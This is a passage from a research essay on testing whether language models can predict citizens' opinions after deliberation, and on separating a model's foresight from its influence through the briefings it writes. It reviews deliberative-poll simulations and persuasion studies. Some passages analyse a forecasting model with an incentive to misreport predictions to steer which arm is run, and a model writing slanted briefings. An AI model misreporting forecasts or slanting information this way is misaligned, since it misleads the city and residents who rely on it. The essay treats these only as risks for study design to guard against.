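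But an incentive of this kind changes a model only if it is part of the model's training. Everitt and colleagues note that a finished system may receive no reward when people use it, although it still behaves as if pursuing the reward from its training. If a city erases some of a finished commercial model's answers, it gets a fair measurement of foresight, but the model keeps writing briefings as before. Training on erased cases would be much more expensive, because each one needs its own survey.

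In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose removing the feedback altogether. Their predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its released predictions would never serve as a reward. Their argument is theoretical and concerns a component that assigns probabilities to statements. It doesn't cover honest mistakes due to limited data, and someone could still build the predictor into a system that pursues goals. Even if the argument is correct, a model with no incentive from feedback could still write a slanted briefing, so the experiment would still need to measure H.

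### One prediction for each arm

If the model makes a separate prediction for each arm, such as 50% after the librarians' briefing and 61% after its own, the 11-point difference is its prediction of its own influence. Researchers can compare that difference with M − H. A model might predict both results exactly and still have an influence of 11 points.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows when such predictions have a stable target. In one of its examples, a forecaster must say whether Covid-19 cases will be few or many. If the forecast puts the chance of many cases above one half, the government imposes distancing and cases stay low. Otherwise, it does nothing and cases rise. No single forecast can be right, but the forecaster can say that cases will be many without distancing and few with it, and this pair of forecasts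 is correct whatever the government does.

The target is stable if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the variable the forecaster conditions on, here distancing, and if no hidden common cause links distancing to the outcome. If a researcher knows only which variables can affect which others, these conditions are also necessary, in the sense that unless both hold, there is some possible world in which no forecast is correct.

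Random assignment to arms addresses the hidden common cause, and sealing the prediction prevents its announcement from affecting the outcome. The prediction can still affect the outcome through the briefing if the researcher defines an arm as "whatever the model writes", because the model can make a prediction and then write a text to suit it. To prevent this, the researcher should define each arm by its exact text, freezing both briefings before asking what residents will support after reading each one. A stable target is harder to get for a chatbot than for a leaflet because a conversation has no text to freeze.

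Even with a stable target, ordinary scoring can reward a wrong prediction if the predictions determine which arm is run. Suppose the model predicts individual yes-or-no answers, and a briefing leaves residents evenly split. A correct forecast of 50% then has an expected squared error of 0.25 per resident. If another briefing brings 90% of them to support the charge, a correct forecast has an expected squared error of only 0.09. If the city read the predictions before choosing a single briefing, the model would have an incentive to misreport so that the city chose the briefing with the more predictable result. *Conditional Forecasts* proves that ordinary scoring rules cannot, in general, remove this incentive.

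Assigning residents by lottery removes the problem because the predictions no longer affect who reads what. The expected total score is then a sum over the arms with fixed weights, and each arm's part is highest when its prediction is correct. Another remedy in the paper is to score an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the resulting distribution of outcomes, so that an easily predicted arm brings no advantage. Comparing a predicted percentage with the percentage in a large sample comes close to this, because a correct prediction has an error near zero in every arm.

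The paper also distinguishes predictions that can be checked by observation from predictions about conditions that never occur. If the city never runs the librarians' arm, the model can give any value for H without affecting its score.

### Does an unread prediction describe the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if its answer were never read. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, Heitzig argues, the oracle has described a situation the reader isn't in. People consult oracles to learn something and act on it, and he doesn't regard that influence as a fault.

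Heitzig worries that several predictions may each come true once people hear them. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Her chance becomes 10% if the oracle announces 10%, and 90% if it announces 90%. An oracle that picks one of these makes a decision about her company that she never asked it to make. He proposes that it report a range instead, using a rule that leaves it no choice. For simple questions, and if people's reactions to the answer are suitably regular, the range runs from the probability if the oracle says nothing to the value reached by repeatedly announcing a probability and updating it for people's reactions until it stops changing. The same idea would give a range from 6 to 10.5 for the fictional company above.

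The objection is strongest when the prediction is about a future event that readers can affect. If the city plans to publish "62% would support the charge" a month before a referendum on it, a prediction that assumes no announcement may well be wrong about the vote. The objection is weaker when the prediction replaces a deliberation that nobody will hold. The city then wants to know what residents would have concluded if librarians or a mini-public had informed them, which is a question about a situation that won't occur, however the city words it.

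The objection also doesn't undermine the test of foresight. Residents in the librarians' arm haven't read the prediction or the model's briefing, so the assumption is true for them. Validation and use may need different conditions. The researcher keeps the prediction sealed to test whether the model can foresee H, but needs another arm, in which residents see the prediction, to find out what will happen when the city publishes predictions.

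Sometimes both conditions give the same answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer on a list would still be the best after people heard it. If support for the charge is 70% and announcements move it by a few points, whether a majority supports the charge is such a question. If support is close to half, it may not be. For example, if announcements had as strong an effect as in the joke experiment, announcing 62% would raise support from 48% to 53% and create the predicted majority.

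### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals use a similar sealed prediction in silent trials. A model runs on current patients, and the hospital records its predictions but hides them from clinicians, so the predictions can't affect treatment or outcomes. This measures foresight under existing care, much as the librarians' arm measures foresight under the librarians' briefing.

A good result in a silent trial doesn't show that using the model will help anyone. The radiotherapy model that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe would probably do well in one, because it does harm only once the hospital acts on its predictions.

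A model's accuracy can improve while patients do worse, as in this invented example. A hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Sixty of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. The hospital then adopts the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, and the number of survivors in that group falls to 20. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates patients, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, while 20 more patients die within six months.

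Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that harmful models can gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme assumptions about the treatment. They also show that a rise in AUC can indicate harm or benefit, depending on whom the hospital treated before. When a hospital starts treating only patients with good predictions, a rise indicates harm if it used to treat everyone, but benefit if it used to treat no one, because the patients who now receive treatment survive more often. Good performance on historical data doesn't show whether a policy is harmful either, because that depends on how the treatment affects the patients who gain or lose it.

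To find out whether showing the predictions helps, a hospital would have to show them to some randomly chosen clinicians and compare patients' outcomes rather than the model's accuracy. A city could do the same by publishing predictions for a random half of its policy questions. Publishing only half would also protect later tests of foresight. If the city published every prediction, residents would have read what people like them supposedly conclude before taking the next survey, and even the librarians' readers would no longer give a clean measurement of H.

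## How well do models predict reflection they did not inform?

To measure foresight alone, a researcher can have people reflect on a held-out source, meaning information that the predicting model did not write, select or summarise. The librarians' briefing in the congestion charge example is such a source, so the 12-point gap between the model's prediction of 62% support and the 50% support among the briefing's readers is all foresight error. The design can't measure the model's influence, because nobody reads what the model would have written.

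Past deliberative polls are an easy source of H, and no current language model could have informed participants in a poll held in 2017 or 2019. A researcher can describe the participants to a model and compare its prediction with the survey taken after deliberation.

### The forecast to beat

An error of 12 points means little without a comparison. A city considering a model has usually already run an ordinary survey, and the simplest forecast is that the survey's result won't change. Suppose 46% of residents supported the charge before anyone informed them. This no-change forecast misses the librarians' 50% by four points, while the model misses it by 12, so the survey gives the city a better forecast than the model does.

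A skill score expresses the comparison as one number:

skill = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ mean squared error of the no-change forecast)

A perfect model scores 1, a model that does as well as the old survey scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Here the score is 1 − 144/16 = −8.

The no-change baseline also shows when a test is too easy. If reflection hardly changes opinion on a question, any model that knows the current polls will come within a few points of the result, which can look like foresight about reflection. Only questions where opinion moved can show whether a model foresaw the movement. Average opinion often moves in deliberative polls, so the no-change forecast is sometimes poor. But if researchers looked at the results and then picked the questions where opinion moved most, they would make the baseline look worse than it is. It's safer to score every question in a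 poll.

### Statistical estimates of informed opinion

Political scientists were predicting informed opinion long before language models. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used surveys from US presidential elections to estimate how people would have voted if they had all been fully informed. The method fits a model in which a person's choice depends on their social group, their political knowledge and the interaction of the two:

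support = a + b × knowledge + c × group + d × (knowledge × group)

The analyst then sets everyone's knowledge to the maximum, keeps their group the same, and averages the predicted answers. Bartels estimated that incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have among fully informed voters.

An invented example shows how this works for the congestion charge. Half the residents drive to work and half do not.

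| Group | Share who are well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Non-drivers | 40% | 70% | 60% |

Current support is 32% among drivers and 64% among non-drivers, or 48% overall. If everyone answered like the well-informed members of their own group, support would be 40% and 70%, or 55% overall. The method therefore predicts a rise of seven points.

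This prediction has no influence on its target, since running a regression doesn't give anyone new information. But it treats differences between informed and uninformed people as the effect of learning. Drivers who already know how the charge works may also be richer or more interested in politics, and teaching other drivers the same facts wouldn't give them those characteristics.

A deliberative poll can test the assumption behind statistical estimates of informed opinion, because it surveys people before and after informing them. Patrick Sturgis's *Knowledge and Collective Preferences* (2003) compares the two methods. Researchers could test a language model's predictions against poll results in the same way, using the statistical estimate as a second baseline alongside a prediction of no change. A model that predicts better than the no-change baseline but no better than a four-term regression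 adds little.

### The Shin-Kori deliberative poll

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran the most direct test of a simulated mini-public against a real one. In 2017, a deliberative poll in South Korea asked citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who chose a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume construction, compared with 59.3% after presentations and study materials and 59.2% after a three-day deliberative session.

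For each of six language models, the researchers created 498 agents. Each agent was a copy of the model instructed to answer as a particular citizen, whose profile listed age, sex, province, occupation and party. The profiles came from real records in the poll's first survey. The researchers drew records of people outside the panel, matching the panel's joint distribution of initial opinion, sex and age. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds.

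The next table gives the percentage of agents in favour of resuming, among those that chose a side. As a more lenient test, the last column adds each model's predicted change to the panel's actual starting point of 57.0% and compares the sum with the panel's final 59.2%.

| | At the start | After the summaries | After the debate | Final error | Error from the panel's real start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
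| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| No-change forecast | 57.0 | 57.0 | 57.0 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | −15.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | −14.2 | −26.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | −10.1 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | −28.6 | −0.3 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | −22.3 | −16.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | −16.2 | −48.2 |

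The no-change forecast is off by 2.2 points from the final result, while the six models are off by 10 to 29 points. The closest model's squared error is about 21 times that of the no-change forecast. All six models also predict a majority for halting construction, but a majority of the real panel favored resuming it.

Much of this error was there before any deliberation. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5 started within sampling error of the panel. Giving the models the right starting point reduces the error a good deal for three of them, but the other three predicted falls of 15 to 46 points where the panel rose by two. With the right starting point, DeepSeek-V4.1 comes closer than the no-change forecast. This could easily be luck, because it is one model out of six on one question, and the intervals around the agents' results extend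 six or seven points on either side.

The choice of baseline depends on how the researcher treats people who are undecided. They made up 35.8% of the panel at the start and 3.3% at the end, and the shares in the table leave them out. Counting everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 21 points. When Jang and colleagues also gave the agents an undecided option, the models' final three-way split (resume, halt or undecided) put between 13% and 29% of people in the wrong category. The no-change forecast puts about 32% there, which is worse than every model. But a researcher could guess without a language model that people who deliberate for three days will mostly make up their minds. A baseline that divides the undecided in the same proportions as everyone else therefore seems fairer, and it puts only about 4% of people in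 the wrong category.

#### Did the agents deliberate?

The accuracy of a model's predicted percentage is not enough to tell whether it simulated deliberation well. Jang and colleagues therefore ran the same agents in a sealed monologue, in which each agent took its three turns but saw only its own earlier statements. The final shares differed from those after the debate by at most nine points, so most of the movement didn't require other agents' arguments.

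In a third condition, the first speaking prompt told each agent which side its real respondent had chosen in the first survey. This brought the final shares to between 43% and 54%, with errors of 5 to 16 points. The improvement came mostly from agents adopting the side in the prompt, which meant they copied some of the no-change forecast. When that side differed from the agent's own answer after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% of agents still ended on it.

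The agents also responded strangely to the source of an argument. The researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 75% switched sides when the label gave no source, 34% when it named an expert and 18% when it named another participant. When the label said the agent had made the argument itself in its last turn, 93% switched. A simulation in which people discount their fellow citizens' arguments misses much of the purpose of a mini-public.

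Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Korean environmental and family policy. On six of seven questions, groups of GPT-6-sol agents reached similar final positions whether all six agents, half of them or none started in favour. The groups usually ended on the side that most of the model's personas had chosen when asked alone. Readers of the transcripts could easily have missed this. Two other language models, acting as judges, scored debates in which no agent changed its mind at least as high for justification and respect as debates in which many did.

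The simulated agents read about 340 Korean characters from each side and heard no experts, while the real panel had study materials, presentations and question sessions. This may explain some of the mismatch, but the agents often moved much further than the panel despite having less information. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. Leike's proposal for simulated mini-publics was more ambitious than this simulation, which gave each agent only five facts and no training on real deliberations. Giving the agents more background may not help much by itself. On the Korean policy questions, GPT-6-sol personas with only demographic details were 30 points from the national surveys on average, and personas that also had an invented life story were 31 points away.

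### America in One Room

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used 72 questions from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 US registered voters. They had five language models answer as personas, each given 13 characteristics of a real participant. They asked each persona the questions, supplied a balanced briefing and asked again. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions for all 526 personas. The other four models answered 20 questions, and three of those models did so for only 100 personas.

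The paper focuses on five items about the other political side, such as whether "those people" are not thinking clearly. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 10, and on four of the five items a higher rating means more hostility.

| | Average change on the five items | Distance from the human change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| No-change forecast | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
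| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

None of the models predicted better than a baseline that assumes no change. DeepSeek V3 came close because its personas barely moved. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile after a balanced briefing, while the real participants became less hostile. The other three models' personas moved in the right direction but, on these figures, five to seven times as far as the participants did.

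Gemini probably overshoots by a factor of about two instead of six, because the human average of −0.21 includes an item scored in the opposite direction from the rest. Agreement with this fifth item, that the other side has good reasons, indicates less hostility, and real participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points. Reversing the item changes the human average to −0.62 and Gemini's to −1.31. GPT-5.1's average is still in the wrong direction, at +0.53. The no-change forecast still has the smallest error, at 0.62 compared with 0.69 for Gemini and 1.15 for GPT-5.1, but its lead over Gemini is now small.

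GPT-5.1 did much better on policy than on partisan hostility. Across 47 policy items, its average change differed from the human change by only 0.04 points. It moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of those items, so errors in both directions may partly cancel in the average. A city asking about road pricing would probably still care more about the policy result.

The comparison is imperfect because the real participants also discussed the issues in moderated groups and heard competing experts, while the personas in the main test only read briefings. Meeting people from the other side may well be what made participants less hostile, and no text would reproduce that. When Wali and Tayyab added remarks from other personas, this reduced GPT-5.1's error, bringing its change to +0.17, but increased Gemini's overshoot to 18 times the human change on their original measure.

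A control condition raises doubt about all the persona results. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile. They interpret this as evidence that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. The result also means that even irrelevant text before the question changes a persona's answer more than deliberation changed the real participants' answers. The change between a model's first and second answers is therefore a poor measure of what it predicts people will learn, unless researchers subtract the change that an irrelevant briefing produces.

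### What the group average conceals

Participants in America in One Room changed their ratings of the other side by an average of 2.09 points, up or down, but the group average moved by only 0.21 because most individual changes cancelled out. A forecast of no change can therefore be accurate for the group average but inaccurate for individual participants.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured this reshuffling in two online deliberative polls with control groups who only took the survey twice, with no briefing. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs swap as keep it. In the 2022 poll, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, the median correlation across 71 questions was 0.248, compared with 0.296 in the control group.

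These correlations mean that about 38% of pairs swapped places after deliberation, compared with about 35% of pairs who had only answered the survey twice. Deliberation increased reordering on 69 of the 71 questions, so the effect seems real, but most of the reordering happens without it because people give somewhat different answers on different days. A good deal of the variation in people's second answers is therefore unpredictable for any model, and a control group shows how much.

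Errors about individuals that cancel out in the total don't matter to a city that only wants a percentage, but they do matter in a system that gives each citizen a digital representative, as Jarrett and colleagues imagined.

Simulated groups can also understate disagreement. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used language-model agents to replay 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. Each agent started from the answer one participant gave before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, while the agents agreed in 85.2% of these groups without extended reasoning and 95.6% with it.

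The choice of those 45 groups matters because silent participants make human consensus look rarer than it is. Across all 100 groups, the human consensus rate was 24.0% when counting silent members' last recorded answers and 57.0% when counting only people who had posted. Shao chose the 45-group comparison after seeing the results, but a separate comparison based on answers that people had submitted gave almost the same gaps.

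The result may not carry over to endorsement because the puzzle, unlike road pricing, has a correct answer. In a small test on the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups, the agents converged less than the humans. But models can also produce too little variety in ordinary surveys. In Jang and colleagues' work, two Korean survey respondents with the same sex, age band, education and region chose the same first and second priorities 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two GPT-6-sol personas with the same characteristics. A simulated mini-public could therefore get the majority right but badly understate the minority.

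### Asking for a forecast directly

Jang and colleagues, like Wali and Tayyab, had models play citizens and counted the answers. A researcher could instead describe the poll to a model and ask what percentage will support the policy afterwards. A model may forecast well even if it plays citizens poorly, and its forecast could draw on the results of earlier polls, which a model doesn't need in order to play a citizen.

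The best evidence for direct forecasts comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of experiments and asked how large the effects would be. The models used extended reasoning, had no web access, and predicted results first released after their developers' stated training cutoffs. She measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome to compare experiments with different units.

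On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.021. Predicting no change for every question gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's skill score relative to the no-change prediction was therefore about 0.47. GPT-5.1, whose personas became more hostile in the America in One Room test, had a skill score of about 0.25 on the same questions.

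This suggests that the failures of role-play don't settle how well models can foresee reflection. But the comparison differs in several ways at once. Vivalt's models forecast directly, reasoned first and predicted the effects of economic programmes, and few of those effects depend on people weighing arguments about a contested policy.

Reasoning alone doesn't seem to correct the errors of role-play. It increased the excess agreement in Shao's groups. In Wali and Tayyab's exploratory tests, Gemini no longer moved in the wrong direction on any of the five items when asked to reason step by step, but it still overshot by a factor of about 5.7 on their measure.

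Role-play has done well on simpler tasks. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, and the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies. A high correlation shows that a model can distinguish large effects from small ones, but it would be just as high if every prediction were three times too large, so it doesn't show that the model is more accurate than always predicting no effect. The stimuli in survey experiments are also much shorter than a deliberation.

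Training might also help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before this training. Deliberative polls offer far less training data.

Predicting which arguments will persuade a particular person seems harder. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their minds. They matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same post and asked eight models to judge each reply. Half the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the models played the original poster, the best, GPT-5.5, was right about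 59% of the time and the worst about 54%.

All the models were more likely to predict that a reply would fail when they were asked, as outside observers, how the poster would react, so direct questions may introduce a bias of their own. A forecast for a whole population could still be accurate if such errors averaged out, but they also follow patterns. People were more likely to change their minds after replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. If a model judges briefings the same way, it will tend to underestimate the effect of a fact that residents hadn't considered.

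### Is the source really held out?

When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models in the Shin-Kori test recalled the real outcome, that the panel had recommended resuming construction. A direct forecast of that poll would therefore provide almost no evidence of foresight.

To find out whether this knowledge affected the role-play, the researchers renamed the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2", removed the date and replaced the local place names. No model came more than two points closer to the panel's final result, and three moved further away, by 7, 17 and 26 points. GPT-6-luna moved the most, with its final support for resuming falling from 45% to 19%.

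Knowing the outcome therefore doesn't explain why the models missed it. The larger errors under fictional names might mean that recall had helped those three models, in which case the original results overstate their foresight. They might also mean that the models' answers depend heavily on incidental wording. The summaries still mentioned Fukushima and the real construction costs, so a model might have recognised the case despite the fictional names.

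Shao's disguise, which replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, had a clearer effect. The reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7% of groups, but the share of groups that agreed on the correct answer fell from 84.0% to 24.7%. This drop is consistent with the agents having recalled a famous puzzle, though the reworded rule was also less natural and may have been harder to follow.

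Testing a model on results published after its training cutoff guards against recall better than disguising older results. Vivalt kept only papers whose results appeared after a model's cutoff and searched for earlier public mentions of the findings. She also asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none from the papers she kept, but some from papers she had already excluded. For deliberative polls, the equivalent is to seal the model's forecast before the poll takes place.

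A new poll has the opposite problem, because its sources may contain text from language models. Suppose the librarians write their briefing in 2026 from newspaper articles, council reports and websites. If the predicting model drafted some of that material, it influences residents through the briefing, even though the residents never use a chatbot. The difference P − H then includes some of that influence, and the model may appear to have more foresight than it does.

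It might not be enough to exclude only text written by the predicting model. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. If models share a view of which arguments matter, a council report drafted by one company's model could move residents towards what another company's model predicted. Using an old poll avoids this problem, but the model may recall the results from its training data. A new poll prevents such recall, but it is harder to be sure that its sources contain no model-written text. The cleanest test would be a new poll whose briefing is written from interviews, official data and documents that predate widely used chatbots, though this would rule out much recent evidence.

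Residents could also find their own information, which is closer to how most people inform themselves, but then the researcher can't control the sources. Search engines may place a model-written summary above the results, and some residents will ask a chatbot. Residents may also read entirely different things, so another team can't repeat the process exactly.

In randomised trials in the UK, conversations with AI models increased political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). That is reassuring about knowledge, but equal knowledge doesn't imply equal endorsement, because two residents can learn equally many true facts and still reach opposite conclusions about the charge.

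Researchers can let residents direct their own reflection while limiting their exposure to model-written text by giving them a search tool that covers a fixed archive and has generated summaries switched off. If researchers record which pages residents open, they can check whether those who read model-written pages ended closer to the model's prediction. But residents choose what to read, so a difference between the groups may reflect the views they already held.

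## Does a human-written comparison briefing reveal the model's influence?

A held-out source is enough to test foresight, but the city needs a second arm to measure influence. It randomly assigns half of its sample to read the model's briefing on the congestion charge and the other half to read the librarians' briefing. If 61% of the model's readers and 50% of the librarians' readers support the charge, the model's influence relative to these librarians is 11 percentage points.

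That figure is specific to these two texts as well as their two authors. The same librarians might have written a rather different briefing a week later, so it's better to collect several briefings from each author and give each resident one at random.

### What should the two briefings share?

If the model writes four pages and the librarians write one, the 11 points may reflect length more than authorship. A sensible rule is to match whatever the city would fix in advance no matter who wrote the briefing, usually the word limit, the reading level, the layout and the time residents have to read. The researcher should put these limits in the instructions to both authors. Adjusting for length afterwards is riskier. If one briefing is longer because its author included more considerations, the adjustment would remove part of the influence.

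To test whether the model's choice of facts influences people, the researcher should let the two briefings differ in which facts they include. If an editor notices that the model never mentions shop takings and adds a paragraph on them so that the briefings match, the edited briefing may well be better, but the experiment can no longer detect the effect of the omission.

It is harder to decide whether to equalize the number of facts. If the model's two-page briefing contains thirty claims and the librarians' contains fifteen, the model's may move opinion further just because it is denser, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest. A city that wants to know what would happen if it replaced its librarians with the model should keep this difference. A researcher who wants to know whether the model picks slanted facts should require the same number of claims in both briefings.

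Studies disagree on whether conversation is more persuasive than a written message. It was in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two studies on controversial US issues and found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Researchers can't assume that format has no effect, so they should compare a chatbot with a human who also answers questions, such as a librarian typing in the same chat window.

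*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment that instead gives all participants the same policy primer. Some then go straight to a group discussion, some first follow written instructions for reflecting, and some first reflect in a dialogue with an AI system. The choice of facts in the primer can't explain a difference between these groups, although the dialogue may introduce other facts.

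### Who chose the facts, and who wrote the prose?

The basic comparison changes two things at once, because the model both selects the facts and words them. A researcher can separate the two effects by testing all four combinations of human or model selection with human or model wording.

1. The librarians and the model each choose twenty facts and list them as bare statements.
2. Each list goes to both writers, who must use every statement and add nothing.
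3. A checker who doesn't know who wrote what looks for additions and omissions.
4. The researcher randomly gives each resident one of the four resulting briefings.

The table gives invented percentages of residents who support the charge.

| | Librarians wrote the prose | Model wrote the prose |
|---|---|---|
| Librarians chose the facts | 50 | 52 |
| Model chose the facts | 58 | 61 |

Switching from the librarians' facts to the model's raises support by 8 points when the librarians write the prose and by 9 when the model does, or 8.5 on average. Switching from the librarians' prose to the model's raises support by 2 or 3 points, depending on whose facts are used, or 2.5 on average. The two averages add up to the full 11-point difference, as they always do in this design.

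The city can use this split to choose a remedy. Letting librarians rewrite the model's briefing would leave 8 of the 11 points in place, while letting the model write up the librarians' facts would leave only 2. If wording had accounted for most of the difference, letting librarians rewrite the briefing would have been the better remedy.

Facts can't be completely separated from the prose that states them. "The charge costs £8 a day" and "the charge costs £2,000 a year" state the same fact about someone who drives in 250 times a year, but they may affect readers differently. The researcher has to decide whether to fix such choices in the list of facts or leave them to the writers, and who chooses the order of the facts. Requiring both writers to use every statement also makes them include points they would have dropped, so their briefings may be clumsier than what either would write freely.

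### Persuasive messages for an assigned side

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of policy messages written by models and by people. It reports three preregistered experiments, run in November and December 2022 with 4,829 US participants. The first concerned a ban on smoking in public places (1,203 participants) and the second a ban on assault weapons (2,016). For each, OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote 50 messages in favour of the ban, and 50 people recruited online wrote another 50 from the same prompt. The most persuasive human writer would win $100.

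Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message. A control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. Another group read model-written messages chosen by other people, who had each seen five and picked the one they thought most persuasive.

| Change in support relative to the control group | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
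| Model's message | +3.62 | +1.81 |
| Human-written message | +3.36 | +2.35 |
| Model's message, picked by a person | +5.04 | +2.35 |
| Model's message compared with human-written (95% interval) | +0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) |

The third experiment had 1,610 participants and no human-written messages. It covered a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration, and the model's messages raised support by 3.15 points on average.

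The model and the lay writers were thus about equally persuasive, within a few points. But the models were much weaker than today's. In Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about seven points, though on different issues and in the UK. Bai and colleagues also note that professional campaigners might have written more persuasive messages than the lay writers.

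The texts were not closely matched. The model's messages averaged 237 words and the human-written ones 200, and the model's vocabulary was about one school grade harder. In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, the co-author Robb Willer says that only the essays' content varied. That is right in the sense that participants were not told who wrote them, but the differences in content included length. If length helps to persuade, the model was somewhat less persuasive per word.

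A more basic limit is that the researchers assigned the side each author argued for. Everyone who wrote a message also had to support the policy already, with a rating of at least 60. The experiment therefore measures how far each author can move people in a given direction, whereas in an ordinary briefing the author also chooses the direction by selecting facts and deciding what to emphasize.

For example, suppose that 46% of residents support the charge before reading a briefing. When the city asks the librarians and the model to argue for the charge, support rises to 64% among the readers of each. When it asks both for balanced briefings, support rises to 50% among the librarians' readers and 61% among the model's. A persuasion experiment would show no difference between the librarians and the model, but the model's balanced briefing has an influence of 11 points relative to the librarians'.

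Equally persuasive texts can also have very different content. Software that scores analytical language gave the model's messages an average of 83 and the human-written ones 59. Readers rated the writers of the model's messages as better informed, less angry and less inclined to tell stories. In an exploratory analysis, the model's messages worked better on people who already supported the policy, by about 0.05 points for each point of initial support, so someone who started at 80 would move 2.5 points further than someone who started at 30. The human-written messages showed no such pattern. So two briefings with the same average effect could persuade different residents.

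### Conversations with models compared with deliberative polls

Hewitt and colleagues' DeliberationBench compares models with a process that people run. It is closer to what a city needs than the persuasion experiments are, because nobody told its models which side to take.

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 US participants online and had them rate policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with a chatbot. The experiment covered 65 proposals from four deliberative polls, 29 on US policy and 36 on how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic, and the rest discussed travel. The instructions encouraged the first group to explore their own views and treat the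 chatbot as a discussion partner. On average, they talked for ten minutes and sent 6.6 messages.

After these discussions, participants' ratings of a proposal had changed by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on chatbots, counting changes in either direction. Some of that change would have happened without any discussion.

For each proposal, the researchers then compared the average shift after the conversations with the average shift in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too. The association was significant for US policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01), and it also held within political parties and among people with similar initial views. In the travel group, it was not significant for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). But the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, a third as many as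 the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect.

#### How close is the resemblance?

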